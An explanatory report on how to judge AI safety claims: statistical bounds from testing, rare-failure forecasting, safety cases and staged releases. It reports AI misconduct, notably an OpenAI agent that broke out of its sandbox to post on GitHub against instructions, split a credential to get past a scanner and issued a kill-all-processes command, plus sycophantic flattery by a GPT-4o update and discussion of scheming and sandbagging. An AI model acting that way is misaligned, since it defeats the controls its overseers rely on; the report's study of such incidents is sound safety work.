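With x = 0.01 and y = 0.001, the worst case is 0.01099, or about 1.1 in 100, which is eleven times the 1 in 1,000 in the expert's statement. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. If the expert were 99% sure of 1 in a million, the result would still be about 1 in 100. To support 1 in 1,000 through a stronger claim of 1 in 10,000, the expert would need to be 99.91% sure of that claim. Doubts of this kind add up in a written safety argument with many steps.

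Bishop and colleagues accept that this worst case is too pessimistic to be useful before any testing. A few successful tests reduce it sharply, because a system that always fails would fail the first one. An expert who is 99% sure that the probability of failure per demand is no worse than 1 in 2,000 can support a claim of only 0.0105 at first. After 50 demands without a failure, the worst case drops to 0.000573, very close to the original claim. Expert belief and testing therefore work much better together than either alone. A tester without such a belief needs 4,602 failure-free demands to be 99% confident of 1 in 1,000.

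No number of clean tests can make the worst case better than y unless the expert also sees some chance that the system has no faults. The tests must also represent real use, with every failure correctly identified. If the expert's 1% doubt is a worry that the tests are the wrong ones, passing 50 of them does little to reduce it.

The licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, shows expert judgement working within such limits. Its protection software was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but in the early 1990s the experts couldn't agree that the evidence was strong enough to show this. A review found that at most one failure in 1,000 demands would be enough, partly because the plant had a simpler hardware system as backup, and the regulators accepted that. Extensive testing after the licensing supported the experts' fairly modest claim of 1 in 1,000 with high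 confidence.

Researchers have since extended the worst-case idea into a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can justify. As *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains, the assessor then updates every prior distribution consistent with those beliefs on the test results and reports the least favourable answer. This avoids a common problem in ordinary Bayesian work, where someone chooses a prior distribution for convenience and doesn't notice that most of the conclusion comes from that choice.

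*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) examines how much driving is needed to support safety claims about self-driving cars. In 2013, American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no worse, the rule of three requires about 275 million miles without a fatality, which matches an earlier RAND Corporation estimate. The paper finds that 69 million miles could be enough, but only for an assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. An assessor who is only 10% sure of this beforehand would need 476 million.

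The assessor's starting odds explain the difference. An assessor who starts 90% sure that the car is good enough has odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so the road test only has to roughly double them. An assessor who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9 and needs the test to multiply them by 171. The two kinds of confidence also mean different things. A car worse than a human driver would rarely pass the 275-million-mile test, whereas a pass after 69 million miles leaves the first assessor 95% sure that this particular car is good enough.

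Whether 69 million is a fair figure depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest it could rest on backup systems simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. It is hard to think of an equally simple backup that would make a chatbot's answers safe. OpenAI's layers of protection for GPT-5 came closest to such a backup, but AISI's jailbreak got past all of them.

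### Estimating failures that are too rare to count

Defenders of short tests can reply that only counting failures wastes information. A model that refuses a dangerous request today might comply on the thousandth attempt, and testers can measure how close it came to complying. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly at Anthropic, presents a forecasting method based on this idea.

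In one forecasting method, researchers estimate the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to each test prompt, either by sampling many answers or by reading the probability of a particular answer directly from the model. The few worst prompts usually account for most of the danger, so the researchers plot the ten highest probabilities on a scale where, according to extreme value theory, the worst cases should fall roughly on a straight line as the number of prompts grows. They then extend the line to forecast the highest probability among many more prompts than they tested.

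The forecasts were fairly good. When the team used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, as were 72% of forecasts across a wider range of settings. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. It also predicted reasonably well when a model would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, though such answers may not reflect what the model does on open-ended tasks.

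An estimate that may be off by a factor of ten is much better than none, but if the forecast is 3,000 failures a day, the true number could be 300 or 30,000. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over increases in volume of up to a thousandfold. A thousandfold increase from 100,000 test conversations covers a single day of the traffic assumed above. They think the line could extend further, which is plausible but untested. They also assumed that users' prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt to what they see. The second assumption is harder to accept for misuse.

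Another approach makes the failure more common before measuring it. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, started with small models that extra training had made safer. In one example, the model was supposed to compare secret codes without leaking timing information, and 2,000 attempts would typically show no failure. The researchers gradually reversed the change that safety training had made to the model's word probabilities until failures became frequent. They then counted the failures and worked back to an estimate of the safety-trained model's failure rate.

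With about 1,000 labelled attempts, the method could estimate rates as low as about 1 in 100,000, and 37 of its 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. But it requires the model from before and after safety training, with full access to its word probabilities, which developers have and most outside evaluators don't. It also measures one known kind of failure on given prompts, so it can't discover new kinds.

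*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) shows that similar reductions in testing are possible on ordinary tasks. It distinguished between models that get fewer than 1 in 1,000 school maths problems wrong by concentrating on the questions each model was most likely to miss and correcting for that selection. These methods can also fail. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that some estimates collapse to exactly zero, which a developer could mistake for a good result.

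Failures that nobody thought to list need a different approach. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a running upper bound on the chance that the next input will reveal a new type of failure. Testers stop once the bound falls below a limit they chose in advance. The guarantee holds even if they watch the results as they go, whereas the rule of three assumes that they fixed the number of trials beforehand. But the guarantee covers only inputs like those in the test, and it assumes that the inputs are independent.

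### Trials that are not independent

Suppose the 100,000 clean conversations came from 1,000 prompts, each repeated 100 times, and the model responds to each prompt in much the same way every time. The testers then have closer to 1,000 independent trials. The bound rises from 3 in 100,000 to 3 in 1,000, and the possible failures rise from 3,000 a day to 300,000. Testing many slight variations of the same prompt would cause a milder version of this problem.

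Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that doubt about whether test results are independent can change the conclusion. Unless an assessor begins with enough confidence in a system, a long run of tests without failures can eventually lower that confidence. If failures come in clusters, an unreliable system can go a very long time without one, so as the run gets longer, clustering may become a better explanation for it than a low failure rate. In some cases, a few scattered failures would be more reassuring than none, because they are evidence against clustering. Salako and Zhao also found cases where an assessor can assume independence without undermining the claim.

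Hidden differences between attackers cause a similar problem. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which each campaign either succeeds at every step or fails at every step. If one campaign in 100 is the successful kind, each step tested separately succeeds 1% of the time. Multiplying the two rates predicts that a two-step attack will work once in 10,000 campaigns, but it actually works once in 100. Jailbreaks can behave this way, since one that works on the first request will often work on the next. Adding up the protection from several safeguards is risky for the same reason.

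### Tests that differ from use

All these calculations apply to real use only if the tests resemble it. Littlewood and Strigini insisted on this in 1993, and they knew of no way to test software in one environment and work out its reliability in another.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* shows that the strength of a safety claim can depend heavily on whether an AI agent keeps its progress after a failure. Evaluators often split a dangerous task into milestones, start the agent at each one and see whether it gets past. Suppose there are four milestones and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, evaluators can claim with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same claim holds for only 10 attempts. An evaluator who doesn't know whether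 real agents will be able to save their work can safely make the claim for only 10 attempts.

Even that number requires what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than it was in the test. Better tools, help from a user or lessons from earlier attempts could each make this assumption false, and the test doesn't measure whether it holds.

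Records from real use avoid some of this guesswork, but they have to be detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides when a self-driving car should intervene. The software can make the car brake for no reason or miss a real danger, and a log that records only "failure" doesn't show which happened. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. An AI developer whose records combined needless refusals with harmful answers could have the same problem, including during a staged release, when the record from the first users is supposed to justify admitting more users.

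## The case for written safety arguments

A clean test record supports only a modest claim about safety, so experts who want to claim more must also rely on what they know or believe about the system. Developers usually publish little of this reasoning, so readers of a system card often have to guess what the developer assumed. Supporters of safety cases want developers to write out the whole argument so that other people can challenge it.

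A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long written them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument about a given context, so a case for one use of a model doesn't automatically cover another. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, think developers of the most advanced systems should be able to explain why they consider those systems safe enough to develop or release, and suggest safety cases as one way to do it.

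A safety case for Claude Opus 5.5 would have made Anthropic's reliance on its earlier judgement of Mythos 5.1 an explicit step in the argument. Readers who doubted that judgement could then have seen which later conclusions depended on it.

### A small safety case

Many AI safety cases use a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false, evidence as something that establishes facts, such as a test result, and an argument as the rule that connects the two. Critics then look for defeaters, specific reasons why a step might be false.

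Suppose a developer wants to show that a model cannot give serious help with a cyberattack. The developer first has to define "serious help", for instance as letting someone with basic skills do what used to require a professional. It can then divide the claim into four smaller ones.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Routes: the developer has listed every way a model could give serious help, such as finding flaws or writing attack code | Studies of past attacks, expert judgement | Someone invents a new kind of attack |
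| Tasks: a model that helps by a listed route must be able to do at least one of the test tasks | Comparison of the tasks with real attacks | The tasks are harder than a real attack |
| Results: the model failed every task in two weeks of tests | Scores and logs | The marking software counted working attacks as failures |
| Reach: if testers couldn't get the model to do a task, no attacker will while the model is on release | Record of the testers' elicitation | Better supporting software appears next month |

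If all four are true, the top claim follows. Short tests support Results directly. They support Reach least, because it is a prediction about what many people with months to spare and newer tools will manage, and the testers have evidence only from their own two weeks. This kind of claim has failed before. For example, better software made GPT-4 Turbo far more capable at exploiting buffer overflows.

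The Routes claim is also hard to support, because nobody can test a model on an attack that doesn't exist yet. In a template by Goemans and colleagues, the developer watches for new attacks after release. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) expands the template with a hypothetical developer, who claims that it would detect any new type of attack within one day, revise its safety case within five days, and take the model offline within one more day. The developer also claims that no new type of attack has ever cost more than $1 billion in the seven days after its detection, and infers that AI-enabled ones won't either.

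The evidence for the last day is a successful drill. Barrett and colleagues' defeater is that the company might not follow the drill under pressure, when shutting down its product would be expensive. They also doubt the one-day detection, because attackers try to hide and have sometimes exploited flaws unnoticed for long periods. The $1 billion figure is also counted only from detection, so it leaves out whatever an attacker did before anyone noticed.

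### How Assurance 2.0 judges confidence

Barrett and colleagues tried out Assurance 2.0 on this example. The safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed the method to judge how much confidence to place in a case. The aim is to leave no credible doubt that could change the decision.

The assessor first checks the logic. Each step should be so simple that the conclusion must be true if the statements supporting it are true, which usually requires writing down assumptions that people would otherwise leave out. For example, three jobs that take one day, five days and one day will take a week in total only if the company starts each job as soon as it finishes the previous one. In Assurance 2.0, this assumption becomes a side-claim, which critics can challenge like any other claim.

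At the bottom of the argument, logic no longer helps, and the assessor has to decide whether the evidence is weighty enough to treat a claim as true. It isn't enough for the claim to be probable after the test, because it might have been just as probable before. One measure of weight therefore subtracts the earlier probability from the later one:

P(C | E) − P(C)

An expert who was 95% sure that a model was harmless and is 96% sure after testing has learned very little from the tests. A second test adds most when its result would be surprising given the first result alone, but expected if the claim were true. Two similar benchmarks add less than one benchmark combined with an attempt by skilled attackers to elicit harmful behavior.

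The next stage is to search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a recording of the model writing a working attack. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence. An undercutting defeater is a reason the evidence doesn't support the claim even if the evidence is sound, such as the test tasks being harder than real attacks.

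Under Assurance 2.0, a claim counts as unsupported while any defeater against it is unresolved, and so does every claim above it, including the top-level one. Excellent evidence elsewhere in the argument doesn't make up for this. The developer has to refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or show that what remains is a minor doubt whose risk they can assess and accept.

Accepting the remaining doubt works poorly for surprises. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer who relies on monitoring to catch new attacks will still have some doubt about the monitoring. To accept that doubt, the developer has to estimate the harm from attacks nobody has thought of yet. As a direction for further work, they suggest arguing instead that the system and its surroundings could withstand a surprise.

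### Adding up doubt

Once the logic has held up and the assessor has dealt with the defeaters, Assurance 2.0 allows the assessor to put a probability on each claim at the bottom and carry the numbers up to the top. Suppose a top claim needs ten sub-claims, and an expert is 99% sure of each. Write d for the doubt about a sub-claim, here 1%. The top claim can fail only if at least one sub-claim is false, and the probability of that is never more than the sum of the separate doubts. So

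P(top claim) ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀) = 1 − 0.10 = 0.90

If a safety argument needs ten sub-claims to be true, 99% confidence in each guarantees only 90% confidence in the whole argument. Confidence is this low when no two sub-claims can be false together. If the sub-claims are independent, it is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, which is hardly better. It would stay at 99% only if all ten were certain to be true or false together. Barrett and colleagues list independence among the assumptions behind this kind of lower bound, but the bound holds whether or not the sub-claims are independent.

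| Needed parts | Guaranteed confidence if each is 99% certain | Confidence if the parts are independent | Certainty per part to guarantee 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 93% | 93.2% | 99.29% |
| 10 | 90% | 90.4% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 50% | 60.5% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 0% | 36.6% | 99.95% |

The row with seven parts matches Barrett and colleagues' fragment about taking a model offline within a week, which has three claims with evidence and four side-claims. They expected 99.3% certainty to be extremely difficult to reach for any of the seven. The fragment is also only a small piece of a full case. With more realistic doubts, including 60% confidence in the evidence for one-day detection, the guaranteed confidence fell to zero. Treating the parts as independent gave about 20% confidence.

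A developer can also use this arithmetic to see where more testing would help. With invented probabilities of 90% for Routes, 90% for Tasks, 99% for Results and 80% for Reach, the guaranteed confidence in the small cyber case is 59%. Running enough further tests to remove all doubt about Results would raise it only to 60%. The remaining 40 points of doubt come from Routes, Tasks and Reach, which repeating the same tests doesn't address.

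These totals can mislead because each added claim brings some doubt, so a careful case with many small steps can score lower than a careless one with a few large steps. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to adjust for this by hand, which reintroduces subjective judgement. They also advise using the totals only for comparison, for example to see which part of a case most needs work. In an interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, only one of 19 practitioners had a positive opinion of putting numbers on confidence, and 13 had a negative one.

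It is also unclear where the probabilities at the bottom of the argument should come from. Barrett and colleagues simulated a panel of experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They gave the copies roles such as economist or policy analyst and showed them the panel's earlier answers over up to five rounds. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than the human forecasts. The researchers then used the panel to estimate how likely it was that doubts in the cyber template were true. The estimates were 69% that serious attacks may stay undisclosed and 66% that evaluators may bias their tasks under pressure. Ten runs gave similar answers, but this is weak evidence that the answers are right, because copies of one model are likely to share the same mistakes.

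A safety case may be useful even if nobody believes the final number. To calculate it, the authors have to state which claims they need and how sure they are of each, so a reader can disagree with one claim without rejecting the whole assessment.

### An outside review of DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind has published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to cause severe harm through scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that its developer doesn't intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and what situation it is in, to cause such harm. It then used tests on stand-in tasks to argue that the model lacked at least one of these abilities.

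In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument using Assurance 2.0. Six people spent about a day a week on it for three months. They had DeepMind's paper, its general safety framework and the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise had little contact with the company.

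The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it as research. The paper didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The paper also didn't specify whether the "model" included tools, long-term memory or other software around it. DeepMind said the case covered internal use, but didn't say which teams would use the model or who would oversee them. Internal use could mean a small research group or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android.

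DeepMind's argument also depended on the premise that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers cited two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both accidents required only access to an important system and a failure of the usual checks, not great stealth.

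The CrowdStrike outage is a good counterexample, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone, but Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, so they don't show that a model could do such damage on purpose. They still weaken the premise, because a deliberate fault that looks accidental could get past the same checks.

The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the more important claim that it lacks such stealth in real use. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness. They also found no proof that the model hadn't deliberately underperformed. The safety argument needs the model to lack only one of these two abilities, so the evidence on one could normally support the conclusion even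 if the evidence on the other failed. But both sets of evidence come from behaviour in tests, and a model with both abilities would be well placed to hide them.

The reviewers asked how long the case would stay valid because DeepMind's own work could make it out of date. According to the model card, if a model stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of tests will too. But situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make an AI product more useful, so the company will try to improve them. The reviewers wanted the case to state what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

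They applied a demanding standard, judging the paper as if it supported a release decision, although it may have been a research exercise. Bloomfield had also helped to create the method they used. They praised DeepMind for making its argument unusually explicit, and thought the gaps reflected the state of the field. That explicitness is partly why they could find so many faults, since critics have much less to examine when a developer publishes only scores and a conclusion.

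### When the authors want to prove safety

The people who write a safety case usually know which conclusion their employer would like. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that a team asked to show that a system is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. For example, a cybersecurity team might choose a test task that is too hard for the model, without intending to mislead anyone.

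In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors and defence officials had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. In the official Nimrod Review, published in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, and had treated the safety case largely as paperwork. He concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

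Defenders of safety cases acknowledge the danger and want someone assigned to argue against the case. Leveson recommends that reviewers try to show that the system is unsafe, and the DeepMind reviewers did this. Barrett and colleagues compare this arrangement to a trial, in which a defence lawyer and a prosecutor each argue for one side and their biases partly cancel. They recommend challenges from within the team, then from colleagues who didn't write the case, and then from outsiders. In one example they cite, outside reviewers of a missile defence system found that it could launch by accident.

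The comparison is helpful, but it makes current practice look better than it is. In a trial, the prosecutor can demand evidence and a judge who works for neither side decides the case, whereas the DeepMind reviewers could not demand anything and nobody had to act on their findings. Outside reviewers will correct a developer's bias only if they can see enough of the evidence and a serious objection can delay the decision.

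### Whether there is enough time

Safety cases developed in industries where systems change slowly. According to Lee and colleagues, engineers design an aircraft or a nuclear plant to a detailed specification, look for the ways each part could fail, and can then rely on much of that analysis until the next design change. AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, and a company that builds on someone else's model may not control when that model changes. Car and aircraft engineers also have standards that specify how much checking each level of danger requires. Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI has no equivalent, so developers have to decide for themselves how much is enough.

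The DeepMind review took about four person-months for one round of criticism, and it appeared ten months after the date on Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card. A review at that pace would often finish after the developer had replaced the model. Reviewers could save time by starting during development and checking only what had changed since the last model. Lee and colleagues suggest continually adding new test results and monitoring data to the case. But this works only if somebody also checks whether the old argument still fits the new model.

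The objection is harder to answer for future systems that outperform top human experts. Suppose a developer had to show that such a system added less than a 0.25% risk of existential catastrophe. The developer would need to protect the model from theft by the most capable governments and have strong evidence that the model wasn't scheming. Even if that evidence convinced experts that the probability of scheming was only 3%, the developer would still need another argument to show that the risk of catastrophe was about twelve times lower. That may take many years. A company whose competitors weren't waiting would be tempted to go ahead without a convincing case, and a safety test is of little use if a bad result wouldn't change anyone's plans.

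Developers could respond by making weaker claims that they can support better. They could claim that the probability of cyber losses above a stated amount is below a stated figure, rather than that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They could also look for separate arguments for the same conclusion. Two arguments that are each 90% certain together give 99% certainty if their mistakes are independent, though the DeepMind case shows how easily two arguments can share a weakness.

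These replies work better for today's models than for the future systems in the objection. An honest attempt at a safety case for those systems might fail. It would then be useful mainly for showing the company's leaders how much risk remained and where it came from, and the leaders would still have to be willing to stop.

### OpenAI's proposal

In September 2026 an agent got past OpenAI's internet restrictions during training, and the company paused training on its most capable models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, then called for structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the training process rewards success.) OpenAI calls a safety case an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation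 or nuclear power will be difficult, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

The timing of a safety case matters as much as the document itself, because one finished just before release would come too late to prevent another incident like the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI would also have a member of another team write a dissent report that looks for weaknesses in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk, according to 卜淑情's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The training team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and each could veto the run. OpenAI would also need a plan for immediately pausing all affected training if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case. This partly meets the DeepMind reviewers' demand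 that developers say what would invalidate a case.

The dissenting author and the leaders with a veto would all work for OpenAI, so the plan depends heavily on their willingness to slow down their own company. OpenAI has at least shown that it will sometimes do so, by cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi wasn't sure the proposal would be enough, but thought it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

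By November, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors to complement the safety cases it said it had introduced. One assessor, Apollo Research, will examine four specific claims over four months, thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One claim is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert the company's control during internal use. To settle that claim, Apollo needs records of what the models did while employees were using them, which another round of tests can't provide.

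## The case that only data from use can settle safety

Some people think most safety claims resemble the one Apollo is examining, and that tests alone can't settle them. They think tests can justify letting a few people use a model, but only evidence from that use can justify letting more people use it. Medicine works partly this way, since doctors have discovered the harms of some drugs only after regulators approved them.

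OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) defends a mild version of this view. It argues that test conditions will never perfectly match real use, so a developer should start with limited, monitored access and be ready to pause or withdraw the model. OpenAI still considers tests before release essential. In the stronger version, passing those tests does little more than allow a developer to start collecting data from use, which is the evidence that counts.

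### How a staged release works

A staged release gives access to larger and larger groups of users, and stops if problems appear. The developer has to decide in advance how many people to admit at each stage, what to monitor, which result stops the release, and what evidence is enough to widen access. If it chooses the stopping rule later, it will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

Suppose a developer expects 10 million users to have ten conversations a day each, or 100 million a day in total. It starts with 1,000 users. Software scans every conversation, and staff read whatever it flags. The developer admits ten times as many users after each 14-day period, provided that staff have confirmed no serious failure, such as usable instructions for a weapon, and have no flagged conversations left to read. One confirmed serious failure stops the release.

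| Stage | Users | Conversations in 14 days | 95% upper bound on the failure rate if the stage is clean | Expected failures if the true rate is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 140,000 | about 1 in 47,000 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1.4 million | about 1 in 470,000 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 14 million | about 1 in 4.7 million | 14 |
| 4 | 1 million | 140 million | about 1 in 47 million | 140 |
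| Full release | 10 million | 1.4 billion | – | 1,400 |

The bounds come from the rule of three. If the true failure rate is 1 in a million, the model has about a 21% chance of getting through the first two stages without a failure and almost no chance of getting through the third. If the first failure comes in stage 3 and the developer takes two days to confirm it and withdraw the model, about two more failures would happen before the withdrawal. About 200 would have happened in those two days if the developer had released the model to everyone at once.

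Larger steps carry more risk. After n conversations without a failure, the failure rate could still be 3/n, so a next stage with k times as many conversations could contain about 3k failures. Tenfold steps could produce about 30 failures, and doubling the number of users each time could produce about 6. But full release would take 28 weeks with doubling, compared with eight weeks with tenfold steps.

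The example also assumes that the monitoring catches every failure. If it catches only half, the bounds double. The first users may be unusually careful or friendly, and an attacker can wait for the full release. Nobody will have used the model for more than eight weeks when that release begins.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI followed a looser version of this when it updated ChatGPT in 2025. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes automated tests, safety tests and hands-on checks by experienced staff, followed by an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version while OpenAI looked at their ratings and usage.

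In April 2025, OpenAI put an update to its GPT-4o model through this process, released it, and withdrew it within days. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thinks this change and several others, which had each looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

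The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. None of the expert testers explicitly flagged sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

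The rollout started on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as it should. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

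Two days of ordinary use had revealed what the tests missed, which supports the case for data from use. But the A/B test was also data from use, and it supported the wrong decision because it measured whether people liked the model. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without being told which was which. Of these, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because they felt it understood them and was easy to talk to. An A/B test with ten times as many users would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

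The experts' vague unease was the best warning OpenAI had before the release. The company promised to block future releases because of such impressions, even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to add an "alpha" stage for some updates, which users who want to give direct feedback could opt into.

### A model that kept trying

Limited access worked better for an OpenAI model built to work alone for very long periods, the same model that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI was using it only inside the company, where it did things that the usual release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and described two of the incidents in July 2026.

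In the first, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat system, but the contest rules said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then submitted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point.

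In the second, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner detected an access credential in its code and blocked it. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces that the program rejoined while running. It openly wrote that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI used these failures to write new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low-severity. That rating seems lenient for one of the misses, a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop, which failed only because it timed out.

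OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks, but it didn't say how many tasks the model did in that time. The contest incident also happened during an internal evaluation, so it isn't a pure example of use revealing what tests had missed.

### Harms that take months

Both of those problems appeared soon after people began using the models. Suppose instead that a chatbot starts to make people lonelier only after six months of use. A four-week study would have no average effect to detect, even with a million participants instead of a thousand. A hundred people using a chatbot for a week also can't show how nearly two years of use affects one person.

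Gradual harm is also hard to detect early. If loneliness rises steadily and is 0.26 standard deviations higher after a year, it will be only 0.02 higher after four weeks. (A standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary.) For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, a simple comparison needs about 230 people in each group after a year, but about 39,000 after four weeks.

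Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, think safety work underestimates harms that accumulate because it concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They call this trajectory neglect. They imagine someone who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who read the replies one at a time could approve all of them. But over many sessions the assistant learns which explanations the person accepts, and the person may find it increasingly hard to consider others.

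Li and colleagues give three reasons why slow harms are hard to see. First, a gradual loss of independent judgement leaves no record that anyone can copy and inspect, as a dangerous answer does. Second, the cause is hard to establish, since isolation may be the reason a person uses a chatbot rather than the result. Third, researchers have to choose an outcome, a period and a baseline, and an average can hide a minority who are doing badly.

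Proponents of this case object to inferring "the system is safe for sustained use" from "we found no unacceptable replies in our sample". They don't claim that slow harms are worse than catastrophes, or that repeated use is harmful in general. The inference is invalid, and developers could avoid it by stating how long they followed users and what they measured. The size of the slow harms is less clear.

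### What studies of users have found

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They randomly assigned 981 people to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. They measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use. None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect.

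People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, but as Li and colleagues point out, the researchers hadn't randomised the amount of use, so the extra use may not have been the cause. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't compare using one with using none. The result is mildly reassuring about voices and topics over four weeks, but it provides little evidence about a year of use.

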